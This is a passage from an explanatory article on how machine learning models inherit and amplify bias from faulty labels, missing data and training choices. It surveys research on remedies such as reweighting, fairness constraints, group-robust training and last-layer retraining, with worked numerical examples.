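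Candidates whom only the algorithm would have chosen were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer than those whom both the algorithm and the screeners chose. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer. The gains came from candidates whom the screeners had often passed over, including people without referrals, work experience or degrees from elite universities. Cowgill lists women and racial minorities among those who benefited.

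This is good evidence that a model trained on biased decisions can improve on them, but it comes from one job at one company. The company also made an offer to everyone who passed, so candidates weren't competing for a fixed number of places. At the Fortune 500 firm described earlier, a standard model would have cut the Black and Hispanic share of interviewees by more than half. Cowgill warns that bias over race or gender may be too consistent for an algorithm to overcome, even where decisions about college grades vary enough for it to correct the bias in them.

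Before building a model, an employer can give the same applications to several screeners and measure how often they disagree. High accuracy at predicting past decisions is not reassuring here, because the screeners may have been so consistent that the model has nothing to learn except their bias.

### Quick choices and considered ones

Haste can also make decisions less reliable, but it may specifically push them in favor of the decision-maker's own group. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) asked 981 people to choose films that strangers had recommended. The researchers randomly assigned the recommenders names that suggested their race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes and others had five, with a clock counting down in milliseconds. Participants with 15 minutes were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to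 their own group, compared with 3.1 points for those with five.

The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones. The first ranked films from own-group recommenders 2.7 places higher than other films, and the second ranked them about one place higher.

A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave less support to the role of haste. The men's preference for their own group was small and statistically insignificant in both conditions, and slightly smaller when they were rushed. Yet both algorithms favoured own-group recommenders, by 3.3 places when trained on rushed choices and 1.9 when trained on unhurried ones. The rankings magnified a preference that was hard to detect in the choices. Most of what makes a person pick one film over another is missing from the data, so the algorithm ranks by averages. If two films otherwise look alike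 in the data, a half-point difference in average appeal can put the same one first every time.

Agan and colleagues also studied Facebook, where people scroll through posts quickly but take more care over whom to add as a friend. Among 662 American users, the News Feed ranked posts by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than posts by other friends that the user wanted to see just as much. They found no detectable difference in friend recommendations. The pattern was similar for religion in India. The two algorithms differ in many ways besides the speed of the choices behind them, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

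One remedy is to ask a sample of users what they want to see, learn where their clicks differ from their answers, and adjust the rankings accordingly. Another is to give more weight to slower behaviour, such as writing a comment. The problem extends to professional judgements. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an algorithm that predicts a radiologist's in-the-moment diagnosis, when its builders want the radiologist's considered judgement. An employer could likewise ask recruiters to reassess a sample of old applications without time pressure, and train a model on those decisions if they are less biased.

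### When more inputs make the model worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that giving a model every available variable can backfire when the label is a biased proxy. Builders often do this and expect training to ignore the useless variables.

Suppose police make arrests for half of all offences in one district and a quarter in another. Two people, one from each district, each have two past arrests, so the first has probably committed four offences and the second eight. If people's offending tends to move halfway toward an average of four, the first will commit four more offences and the second six. But the first can expect 4 × 1/2 = 2 arrests and the second only 6 × 1/4 = 1.5. A model that predicts arrests from past arrests and district will rate the first person as the greater risk, although the second will offend more. If it used only past arrests, it would give them the same score.

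The general test is to leave out a variable Z if, among people who are alike in the other inputs X, it is related in opposite directions to the label Y′ and the true outcome Y:

sign Cov(Y, Z | X) = −sign Cov(Y′, Z | X)

This guarantees that the model predicts the true outcome at least as well, provided its prediction is linear in Z. If the label differs from the truth only by random error unrelated to the inputs, the usual advice to include more information holds.

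A builder can calculate a variable's relationship with the label from the training data, but estimating its relationship with the true outcome requires a sample of true outcomes or an assumption. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried a range of assumptions on records of 25,918 felony arrests. Leaving out the neighbourhood improved predictions of simulated offending when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than otherwise similar people. Including it was better when they assumed that those people were sufficiently more likely to offend. If plausible assumptions give different answers, the builder can't tell from the data whether to include the variable.

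They also returned to the health case, using a synthetic dataset that imitates the original records, and compared two models that predicted cost. One used all 150 inputs, and the other dropped past spending and demographic details, leaving 128 measures of current health. At every programme size tested, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. So a builder who has to use cost as the label can still reduce the harm by removing the inputs that mainly help to predict cost.

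### Leaving out the group variable

Removing race or sex from the inputs is the simplest safeguard, and in some settings the law requires it. It helps most when the label is biased against a group and nothing else in the data reveals who belongs to that group. In the hiring example above, the CVs were identical, so without the sex column a model trained to predict hiring would give every applicant the same 35% chance. Real CVs contain many proxies for sex, and if a model can infer an applicant's sex from them, deleting the column changes nothing.

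Deleting the group label from the inputs can widen or narrow the gap between groups if the other inputs only partly reveal group membership. Rambachan and Roth show that the effect depends on whether the people whom human bias causes to be treated differently have records typical of their own group or of the other group.

Keeping race as an input can also be justified when the label is trustworthy. Suppose a model predicts illness itself, with past spending as one input. The same spending indicates more illness in a Black patient than in a white one, and a model that includes race can adjust for this. Without race, the model will tend to underestimate how ill Black patients are, unless other inputs make up for it.

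The health algorithm was biased even though it excluded race, and the new label its manufacturer tested reduced the bias without adding race as an input. Builders need to record group membership separately even when the model must not use it. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the gap only because the hospital had asked patients their race.

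## Matching the repair to the fault in the training data

Records can be faulty even when the label is well chosen. A firm may have no data on many of the women who would have done well, or its managers may have recorded women who did well as poor performers. Both faults lower a group's recorded success rate, so they look alike in the data, but they need different repairs.

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) worked out which repairs succeed against which faults. They started with a population for which the best possible decision rule is known, damaged one group's records in a specified way, and asked whether training on the damaged records still finds that rule.

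### When qualified people go missing

Suppose 180 men and 180 women apply for a job. The best rule selects 90 people from each group, and it can use different information for men and for women. It is wrong about a third of the people it selects and a third of those it rejects, so in each group, 60 of the 90 people selected are qualified, as are 30 of the 90 rejected.

Now suppose two thirds of the qualified women vanish from the data at random, perhaps because they took other jobs before the firm recorded an outcome:

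| | Above the line | Below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 60 qualified, 30 unqualified | 30 qualified, 60 unqualified |
| Women in reality | 60 qualified, 30 unqualified | 30 qualified, 60 unqualified |
| Women in the data | 20 qualified, 30 unqualified | 10 qualified, 60 unqualified |

Unqualified women now outnumber qualified ones even above the line, so a model trained only for accuracy rejects every woman. The model amplifies the bias as well as copying it, because a quarter of the women in the damaged data still qualify. The failure occurs only when the data has noise as well as missing people. If the best rule made no mistakes, the remaining qualified women would all be above the line with no unqualified women among them, and the model would still select them.

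Reweighting makes some examples count for more during training. The weight for qualified women is the number that gives them the same ratio of qualified to unqualified people as the men:

weight = (qualified men / unqualified men) ÷ (recorded qualified women / recorded unqualified women)

The weight here is (90/90) ÷ (30/90) = 3, so training treats the rejection of one qualified woman as three errors. This restores the right answer. Above the line, 20 qualified women count as 60 against 30 unqualified ones, so the model selects the women there. Below it, 10 qualified women count as 30 against 60 unqualified ones, so the model rejects the women there.

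Another repair leaves the data alone and requires equal opportunity, which means training picks the most accurate model among those with the same true positive rate for men and women. The builder can check this only on the damaged data, but that doesn't matter because losing qualified women at random doesn't change the share of them the model selects. The best rule selects 60 of the 90 qualified men and 20 of the 30 remaining qualified women, which is two thirds of each group.

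| Rule | Recorded errors on men | Recorded errors on women | Total | Equal opportunity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule for both groups | 60 | 40 | 100 | Yes |
| Best rule for men, reject all women | 60 | 30 | 90 | No |
| Reject everyone | 90 | 30 | 120 | Yes |

Without the constraint, training selects the second rule. The constraint prevents this because it lets a model reject all the women only if it also rejects all the men, which would cause too many errors on the men's accurate records.

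### When qualified people get the wrong label

Suppose instead that every woman is in the data, but recruiters have recorded a random third of the qualified women as unqualified. The records now list 40 women as qualified and 50 as unqualified above the line, and 20 as qualified and 70 as unqualified below it. A model trained for accuracy again rejects every woman.

Both repairs still work. The records list 60 women as qualified and 120 as unqualified, so reweighting gives each woman recorded as qualified a weight of 2. The weighted count is then 80 qualified to 50 unqualified above the line, and 40 to 70 below it. Equal opportunity works because the best rule selects 40 of the 60 women recorded as qualified, which is still two thirds.

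Equalized odds, which also requires equal false positive rates, now rules out the best rule. That rule selects 30 of the 90 unqualified men (33%) but 50 of the 120 women recorded as unqualified (42%), because 20 of those 50 women are actually qualified. Equalized odds would have worked in the earlier case, where the records of unqualified women were complete.

### Which repair works for which fault

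In the following results from Blum and Stangl, r is the disadvantaged group's share of the population, and η is the chance that the best rule is wrong about a person. Among qualified people in the disadvantaged group, β is the share who stay in the data, and recruiters mislabel a share ν of those who stay.

| Repair | Qualified people missing | Qualified people mislabelled | Both faults |
|---|---|---|---|
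| Equal opportunity | Yes, if (1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β − η] > 0 | Yes, if (1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0 | Yes, if both inequalities below hold |
| Equalized odds | Yes, under the same condition | No | No |
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | No |
| Demographic parity | No | No, but see below | No |

The last column also allows unqualified members of the disadvantaged group to go missing. If β₊ and β₋ are the shares of qualified and unqualified members who stay in the data, equal opportunity recovers the best rule when:

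(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The first inequality holds when, among all the men and women in the data above the line, more are labelled qualified than unqualified. The second holds when the reverse is true below the line. In the example with missing women, 80 people above the line are labelled qualified and 60 unqualified, so the repair succeeds. If women outnumbered men by more than three to one, the repair would fail and the constrained model would reject everyone.

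The repair is most reliable when the disadvantaged group is small, because most of the data then consists of the other group's accurate records. If the disadvantaged group makes up no more than a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong about fewer than a third of people, both inequalities hold for any amount of missing data or mislabelling short of losing everybody.

Demographic parity fails when qualified women are missing from the data, because 50 of the remaining 120 women (42%) are above the line, compared with half the men. To equalise the selection rates, the model has to select some women below the line or reject some men above it. An employer can avoid this if it still has every woman's application and has lost only the outcomes. It can then compare selection rates across all applicants, and the best rule satisfies demographic parity.

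Blum and Stangl appear to be wrong that demographic parity has similar limitations under mislabelling. Wrong labels don't change how many women are above the line, so the best rule still selects 90 of 180 women and 90 of 180 men. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) derived exact conditions under which demographic parity recovers the best rule. When nobody is missing from the data, those conditions reduce to the ones for equal opportunity.

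### Why reweighting can fail when both faults occur

Reweighting relies on the gap between the two groups' recorded success rates. Two faults in the data can cancel out in those rates, leaving no gap for reweighting to correct.

Blum and Stangl give an example in which a quarter of each group is qualified and the best rule makes no mistakes. In a group of 240 women, 60 would be qualified. Two thirds of the 180 unqualified women drop out of the data, leaving 60, and recruiters mislabel half of the qualified women as unqualified. The records now show 30 qualified women out of 120, which is a quarter, the same as for men, so the weight is 1 and reweighting changes nothing. But of the 60 women the best rule would select, 30 are labelled qualified and 30 unqualified, so selecting them all produces as many errors on the training data as rejecting them all.

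If recruiters mislabel slightly more of the women, 33 of the 60, the weight rises to only 1.15. The 27 women still labelled qualified then count as 31, against 33 for the mislabelled women, and the model rejects every woman. Equal opportunity would still give the right answer, because a model that rejected all the women would also have to reject all the qualified men.

The weight is too small here because the absence of unqualified women raises the women's recorded success rate, which hides the effect of the mislabelling. If the missing women had all been qualified, their absence and the mislabelling would both have lowered that rate, and in this model the weight would have been large enough to correct for both. A builder who plans to reweight should therefore check who is missing from the unsuccessful cases as well as the successful ones.

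### What the proof takes for granted

Reweighting depends mainly on the assumption that the two groups have the same base rate. In the damaged data, 20 qualified and 30 unqualified women are above the line, and 10 qualified and 60 unqualified women are below it. The same numbers could come from complete and accurate records of a group in which a quarter of people qualify. In that case, rejecting all the women would be the most accurate rule, and a weight of three would make the model select women of whom only 40% qualify. The table can't distinguish the two cases, so the builder needs outside evidence, such as the women's results on a blind-marked test. Blum and Stangl accept that the assumption won't always be realistic. As an example where it is, they mention crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates.

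The proof also assumes that the best rule is equally accurate for both groups, that the advantaged group's records are sound, and that the damage is random within the disadvantaged group. Real damage is often less even. Suppose 40 qualified women are missing from the data, all from above the line. Only 20 of the 50 who remain are above it, so the best rule appears to have a true positive rate of 40% for women, compared with 67% for men, and an equal-opportunity constraint rules it out. Reweighting still happens to recover the best rule in this case. With a weight of 1.8, qualified women outnumber unqualified women 36 to 30 above the line and are outnumbered 60 to 54 below it. So equal opportunity isn't always the safer repair, even though it does better in the table.

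Finally, the proof assumes unlimited data. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, tested the equalized-odds result on simulated data that met its other assumptions. The minority made up 20% of the population, the best rule was wrong about 40% of people, and the model had only seven parameters. Averaged over all levels of missing data, the repaired model agreed with the best rule on 83.7% of test cases with 300 training examples, 94.2% with 3,000, and 98.2% with 30,000.

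The repair made the model worse on some of the smaller datasets. With 3,000 examples, the unrepaired model was closer to the best rule whenever 20% or fewer of the qualified minority members were missing. The test was hard because the data had 40% noise, and the repair would probably need fewer examples with cleaner data. But a company with a few thousand records and a mild fault could easily make its model worse by applying the repair.

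Unequal base rates were more damaging than small samples. When the best rule selected 80% of the majority and 50% of the minority, the repaired model agreed with it on only 42.3% of minority cases, even with 30,000 training examples. Akpinar and colleagues also found that the repair failed to recover the best rule when one group's labels were noisier than the other's. The best rule then has different true positive rates in the two groups, so requiring equal opportunity instead would also rule it out. This noise differs from the mislabelling in the theorem, which is equally likely to affect a qualified person on either side of the line.

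A builder should also be careful about which data an improvement is measured on. In the same simulations, a different repair, which removes correlations between group membership and the other inputs, seemed to improve accuracy on the biased data but hardly changed it on the original, undamaged data.

### How far the result extends

Sharma and Deshpande relax some of these assumptions for equal opportunity. They show that the repair works if and only if the two inequalities hold. They also allow the best rule to be wrong more often about some people than others, as long as the chance of error never exceeds a limit below one half and the two groups still have equal base rates. In that case, the repair still works if the inequalities hold with this limit in place of η.

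If the system may decline to decide, there no longer needs to be a clean line in each group between people who qualify and people who don't. An abstaining classifier selects people who are very likely to qualify, rejects people who are very unlikely to, and passes on the rest, for instance to a human reviewer. If it has equal true positive rates on the cases it decides, a model trained with the constraint on damaged data will make the same decisions as the abstaining classifier in those cases. A wider band of uncertain cases gives more protection but also means more work for the reviewers.

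Another extension covers any type of model, including ones too simple to express the best possible rule. It requires the best available model to be fair and robust, where robust means that it remains the best when the probabilities in the data shift by up to a small amount ε.

This extension applies only when qualified and unqualified members of the disadvantaged group stay in the data at nearly the same rate, to within 5% if ε is 0.05. The example with missing women is far outside that range, because two thirds of the qualified women are missing and none of the unqualified women are. The extension allows more mislabelling. If ε is still 0.05, the group makes up 20% of the population and nobody is missing, it applies even when recruiters mislabel up to a quarter of the group's qualified members.

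Sharma and Deshpande also give limits for bias that recurs as a firm collects new data. These limits deserve less trust because, when applied to a single round, they exclude some cases that the paper's exact condition allows.

### Which faults do the most damage on real data

The theorem says which repairs can work, but not which faults matter most. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, added faults to the training data in seven datasets, left the test data alone, and measured the gap in true positive rates between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups. In some runs they removed members of the disadvantaged group at random. In others they changed some of that group's positive labels to negative. The table gives results for five of the eight comparisons, in percentage points:

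| What the model predicts, and the groups | No added fault | 80% of the group removed | 20% of positives mislabelled | 80% of positives mislabelled | Strength of proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000, by sex | 8 | 9 | 21 | 52 | 0.93 |
| Disease on chest X-rays, by sex | 1 | 3 | 9 | 40 | 1.00 |
| Low violent crime in a community, by race | 33 | 30 | 39 | 62 | 0.98 |
| No reoffending, by race | 17 | 16 | 21 | 21 | 0.69 |
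| Employment, by race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 0.68 |

The last column shows how well a second model can predict group membership from the other inputs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Ceccon and colleagues found that removing most of a group from the training data made little difference, while mislabelling made a large difference where proxies were strong. They conclude that the research literature overemphasises under-representation. That conclusion is fair for the fault they tested, but they removed people regardless of outcome, which leaves the group's success rate unchanged. Blum and Stangl, by contrast, removed mainly successful members.

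Their models also didn't receive group membership as an input. Blum and Stangl point out that a model can learn from the advantaged group alone if much the same rule works for both groups. Missing examples should matter more where the groups need different rules, as with the smile detector described earlier. The income model shows some of this effect, since its gap was only 9 points with 80% of the women removed but 21 points with all of them removed.

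Who is harmed by label bias depends on how well the inputs predict group membership. On the employment data, the model couldn't easily tell who belonged to the disadvantaged group, so the false negative labels lowered the true positive rate for both groups and the gap between them stayed small. On the chest X-rays, sex was almost perfectly predictable from the image, and the harm fell on women. Removing the inputs most closely tied to group membership reduced the effect of mislabelling, especially on the income data, where those inputs were strong proxies.

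Collecting more data on a disadvantaged group may therefore not narrow the gap if many of the labels are wrong. When 20% of the group's positive labels were wrong, the gap was smaller in six of the eight comparisons if the whole group was left out of training than if it was included. Most of those differences were smaller than the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence for leaving any group out, but better evidence for checking labels before collecting more. Ceccon and colleagues suggest saving scarce, carefully labelled examples from the group for testing the model, where they are more useful than in training.

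### Finding the fault

Ceccon and colleagues combine three measures into a "data bias profile", which a builder can calculate without a clean dataset for comparison. One is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's share. Another is the strength of proxies, as in the table.

The second measure looks for label bias. The builder trains a model and checks how often it gives a higher score to a person with a positive label than to a person with a negative one. Mislabelled people make this harder, because they resemble the positives but sit among the negatives. The measure, called separation difference, is the average of two gaps:

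SD = (Δx + Δw) / 2

Δw compares how well the ranking works within the advantaged group with how well it works within the disadvantaged group. Δx is how often an advantaged positive outranks a disadvantaged negative, minus how often a disadvantaged positive outranks an advantaged negative. A large positive SD is a warning that the disadvantaged group's labels may be less reliable.

When the researchers added one fault at a time, the matching measure rose and the other two stayed roughly flat on nearly all the datasets. But on the COMPAS reoffending data, SD barely changed when they added mislabelling. This is a serious gap because arrest records are among the data people most suspect of label bias. The profile also has no thresholds for excessive bias, and it can't distinguish bad labels from a real difference in how predictable two groups are.

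The profile is also poorly suited to detecting when successful people are missing from the data. If qualified women are left out at random, women's share of the data falls somewhat, but the remaining women are as easy to rank as before. To detect the omission, the builder would have to compare the data with an outside count, such as the number of women who applied or who graduated in the relevant subject.

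A builder who finds label bias should first consider a different label. If the label has to stay and the base rates are plausibly equal, the next option is equal opportunity or reweighting, while equalized odds is a poor choice. Reweighting is often easier to apply because it needs no special training method. Amsterdam, for example, used it on a model that flagged welfare applications for investigation.

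### Whether engineers make the repair

A repair only helps if the people building the system carry it out. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Biased Programmers?*, a randomised experiment with about 400 machine learning engineers. Roughly 80% were students in a machine learning bootcamp at a large research university, who did the task as graded homework, and the rest were freelancers. Each engineer built a model to predict people's maths scores from the kind of biographical details found in a job application, then applied it to 20,000 new people. The researchers compared the resulting 8.2 million predictions with the people's actual results on a standardised international test. They also used the models to score candidates who differed only in gender.

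The engineers were randomly assigned to four groups:

| Group | Training data | Help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (control) | Skewed sample | None |
| 2 | Representative sample | None |
| 3 | Skewed sample | A non-technical reminder that the data might be biased |
| 4 | Skewed sample | The reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on correcting the sample |

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), the trial's public registration, describes the skewed sample as fitting stereotypes about who is good at maths, and so as biased against women. The fault was therefore in who was included in the data, and the test scores were sound. The technical paper in group 4 drew on research into reweighting and into creating extra examples of under-represented cases, so the experiment came close to testing whether engineers will use the repairs above when given instructions.

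Better data helped most, and Cowgill and colleagues attribute most of the bias in the predictions to the skewed training data. About a third of the benefit of representative data came from changes in how the engineers worked. They spent more hours on their models, because an extra hour achieves more with good data, and they responded more strongly to the grading incentives, which the researchers also varied at random.

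The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. The technical guidance reduced bias in the models of engineers who understood it, but most didn't understand it, and their models were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder. The engineers who understood the guidance may have been more skilled to begin with, so better teaching might not bring the others to the same level. A company would probably do better to build the correction into shared code, or have a specialist apply it, than to circulate advice.

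Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that engineers who were women, belonged to minorities or had low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased code. But engineers of the same gender, particularly men, tended to make the same mistakes, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's cancelled out more errors than averaging two men's.

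## Preventing the model from adding bias during training

Training can widen a gap between groups, or create one that the data didn't contain, even when the labels are sound and the sample has been corrected. How much bias training adds depends partly on choices that engineers usually make for accuracy alone, such as the model's size and when to stop training.

### When group is easier to recognise than outcome

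Hall and colleagues studied this using images whose bias they could set exactly. They took standard collections of small images, randomly split the object categories into a positive and a negative class, and created two artificial groups by inverting a share 1/2 − ε of the positive images and 1/2 + ε of the negative ones. At ε = 0.3, for example, they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones. Models trained to predict the class amplified the link between inversion and class at intermediate values of ε, but not at ε = 0, where there was no link.

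Amplification was strongest early in training. The models quickly became accurate on images that fitted the pattern but stayed inaccurate on those that didn't, probably because inversion is easy to detect and relying on it was the fastest way to reduce errors. Amplification declined as the models learned to recognise the objects, then rose slightly at the end. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the model predicted inversion and the objects defined the groups, early training reduced the bias.

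A further experiment varied the difficulty directly. Each image was a blend of two photographs, one showing the class and the other showing the group:

image = η × group photograph + (1 − η) × class photograph

The models reduced the bias when the class photograph was clearer than the group photograph, but began to amplify it as the group photograph became the clearer one.

For a hiring model, this suggests adding inputs that better predict the outcome, such as work samples, and removing inputs that mainly reveal sex or race. A builder can check the condition by testing how well the same inputs predict the outcome and how well they predict sex or race. Hall and colleagues point out that this check may involve building a model that predicts a sensitive trait, which many developers want to avoid.

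*BRIDGE the Gap* describes a similar risk in scoring pupils' written answers. Most high-scoring examples come from pupils who are not English learners, so a model may treat their typical phrasing as a sign of knowledge.

### Choosing settings by more than accuracy

Hall and colleagues found that amplification was high in very small models, lower in mid-sized ones and higher again in large ones. They suggest that small models can learn only the easy signal, while large ones learn both signals and use group membership to become more confident. Overconfidence was only weakly related to amplification. The two rose together among the larger models but moved in opposite directions among the smaller ones.

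Accuracy kept rising with size even after amplification had started to increase, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the increase. The best setting for weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's internal numbers small, also differed between the two measures. Accuracy was highest at 0.00019, while amplification was lowest at 0.00052.

More training data eventually reduced amplification. Models trained on very small datasets also amplified bias less, but probably because they had learned too little to pick up even the bias.

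A builder can therefore measure amplification alongside accuracy when comparing settings, but this requires knowing which group each person in the test data belongs to. The particular values won't carry over to other systems. The study covered only image tasks with two classes and two artificial groups.

### Many weak clues on one side

Training can also make a model favour one answer even when the data contain equal numbers of both. *Feature-wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that predicts gender from photographs of faces. Several features, such as long hair, necklaces and smiling, are slightly more common among women, while the features that point to a man, such as a necktie, are few but strong.

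Suppose a necktie should count for five points toward "man", and weak features such as smiling, long hair and a necklace should each count for one point toward "woman". A man with all four features scores five to three, and the model classifies him correctly. If training doubles the weight of the weak features, the score becomes five to six and the model classifies him as a woman. Few women are misclassified as men, because few weak features point toward "man".

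Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Leino and colleagues showed that it overestimates weak features when data are scarce. They generated data with two equally common classes, one strong feature for each class and 1,000 weak features that all pointed to the same class. Models trained on 100 examples predicted that class about 74% of the time. In similar experiments, the effect shrank with more data.

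This bias is avoidable. Removing it can improve accuracy, but correcting the kind of amplification in the earlier example of nurses and doctors reduces accuracy.

The researchers tested two ways of removing features from a trained model. "Feature parity" removes the least influential features from the side with more features until both sides have the same number. The "experts" method keeps only the most influential features on each side, and the researchers choose the number to keep by searching for the least bias without reducing accuracy. In deep networks, both methods work on the features the network has computed by its last layer.

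The experts method reduced bias on nine of ten datasets, though sometimes only slightly. In a network that predicted whether a celebrity had been rated attractive, it cut the excess of positive predictions from 7.7 percentage points to 0.2, while accuracy rose from 79.6% to 79.9%. On a prostate dataset with 102 cases, it cut the bias from 47.3 points to 9.8 and raised accuracy from 52.7% to 90.2%. But on the generated data, which the researchers designed to show the problem, it only cut the bias from 24.1 points to 23.6. A standard penalty that pushes weak features' weights toward zero cut it to 5.7 points there, but lowered accuracy somewhat.

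These figures measure how often a model predicts a class overall. They don't show whether the repaired celebrity model treated men and women more equally, so a builder would have to separately measure the gap between groups.

### Whether larger models and longer training help

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, derived formulas for how model size, training time and the data affect gaps in error. They define amplification differently from Hall and colleagues, by comparing one shared model with separate models for each group:

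amplification = error gap under the shared model / error gap under separate models

If separate models have errors of 10% and 14%, and a shared model has errors of 8% and 16%, the gap doubles from four points to eight, so the amplification is 2. A value below 1 means sharing a model narrowed the gap.

The theory predicts amplification even when the groups are the same size and no misleading feature links group to outcome. In the simulations on training time, models with more adjustable numbers than training examples generally amplified bias, and the amplification grew as training continued or regularisation weakened. (Regularisation, such as weight decay, keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely.) Smaller models generally narrowed the gap between groups. The theory also predicts that a minority group can still have a higher error no matter how large the model becomes, if the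 minority's data vary in ways the majority's don't.

Training one model on several groups can help a group with noisy labels. Subramonian and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green at random, then flipped 5% of the red digits' labels and 25% of the green ones'. When each colour had its own model, the errors on the two colours were very different. A shared model had similar errors on both because it could learn from the cleaner red examples. These flips went in both directions, unlike the errors of recruiters who consistently underrate women.

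The formulas apply to simplified linear models with roughly normally distributed data, so they are better for deciding what to test than for setting a model's size.

In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) recommend larger networks and longer training, which looks like the opposite advice. When a group is small, its errors add little to the total error that training reduces, so the model first learns what works for the majority. They measured the delay as the extra training the model needed to reach 90% accuracy on the minority after reaching it on the whole dataset. In census data where high-income women made up 3% of the examples, the delay was 416%, so a model that reached 90% on the whole dataset after 100 passes would need about 516 to reach it on these women. In an image dataset where one category had 1% of its usual examples, the delay was 450%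 for the smallest network and 145% for the largest.

The conflict is smaller than it appears, because Bachoc and colleagues mainly measured accuracy on the training examples. A large network can memorise those examples without learning anything that helps it with new members of the minority.

In image generators, the effect of size also depends on whether the model is made deeper. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) trained generators on handwritten digits, 90% sixes and 10% nines. A shallow model roughly reproduced those proportions and deeper ones exaggerated them, while adding parameters without depth made little difference. Some amplification arises after training, when the model generates images. *How I Met Your Bias* found that the same trained model could reduce bias when it generated images in few steps and amplify it when it used many.

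### Training for the worst-served group

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a model can do well while failing a small group. Group-robust training minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over models: max over groups g of (average loss in g)

Here "loss" is the numerical penalty for wrong or unsure predictions. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave a practical method:

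1. Divide the training examples by both trait and label, for example into blond men, dark-haired men, blond women and dark-haired women.
2. Give each group a weight.
3. At each training step, multiply a group's weight by an amount that grows exponentially with its loss, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model in proportion to those weights, so that groups with high losses have more influence.

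Each group combines a trait and a label, so the accuracy within a group is a true positive or true negative rate. Raising the lowest of these rates usually brings a model closer to equalized odds, but doesn't guarantee that the rates will be equal.

Group-robust training fails if the network can fit every training example. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair using 162,770 photographs of celebrities, of which only 1,387 showed blond men. Networks trained the ordinary way correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group, but only 41.1% of new photographs in the group with the lowest accuracy. Networks given group-robust training also scored 41.1%, because once the training loss is near zero in every group, the method has no group to prioritise.

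A strong weight penalty raised the result of group-robust training to 86.7%, and early stopping raised it to 88.3%. With ordinary training, the same measures lowered the result to 37.8% and 25.0%. Early stopping therefore helps when training already protects the worst-served group, but otherwise it can leave a model that has learned only the majority's pattern.

### Retraining only the last layer

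*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) proposes retraining only a network's last layer, which takes less computation. The researchers trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using pictures in which 95% of the birds appeared against the matching background. Accuracy in the lowest-scoring group was 73.8%, but it rose to 93.7% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds but was giving too much weight to the background.

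A network's last layer combines the features it has learned into a decision, so changing that layer can correct the weights:

1. Train the network normally on all the data.
2. Collect a smaller, separate set with equal numbers from every combination of trait and label.
3. Keep the rest of the network fixed and train a new last layer on the balanced set.

The table shows accuracy in the worst-served group, with average accuracy in brackets. Kirichenko and colleagues took the group-robust results from earlier work.

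| Task | Ordinary training | Group-robust training | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 74.9% (98.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) | 92.9% (94.2%) |
| Blond hair | 46.9% (95.3%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 88.3% (91.3%) |
| Whether two sentences agree | 65.9% (82.8%) | 77.7% (81.4%) | 74.7% (82.1%) |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% (92.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) | 70.1% (87.2%) |

The comments task is the closest to a decision about people, since its groups depend on whether a comment mentions a trait such as race or religion. Even after retraining, the model misclassified about 30% of the comments in the group where it performed worst.

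Group-robust training needs group labels for every training example, while last-layer retraining needs them only for the balanced set. Neither method needs a person's group label when the system is in use.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found that retraining the last layer produced significant gains only when the separate set was better balanced than the training data. The experiments varied the balance of both sets while keeping the amount of data constant. Earlier work had suggested that retraining helped even when the separate set was as unbalanced as the training data, which would have made group labels unnecessary.

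They also explained why some methods without group labels had seemed to work. One gave equal weight to each outcome, which can indirectly improve the balance between groups. Another gave more weight to examples that the original model got wrong, many of which come from small groups. This is risky if the outcome labels are biased. If recruiters marked a qualified woman as unqualified and the model predicted that she was qualified, the method would treat the prediction as an error and give her wrong label more weight.

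Last-layer retraining can't recover useful features that a network discards before its last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) found that networks sometimes do this, and that retraining on features from every layer improved results for the worst-served group.

### Why balanced data may not be enough

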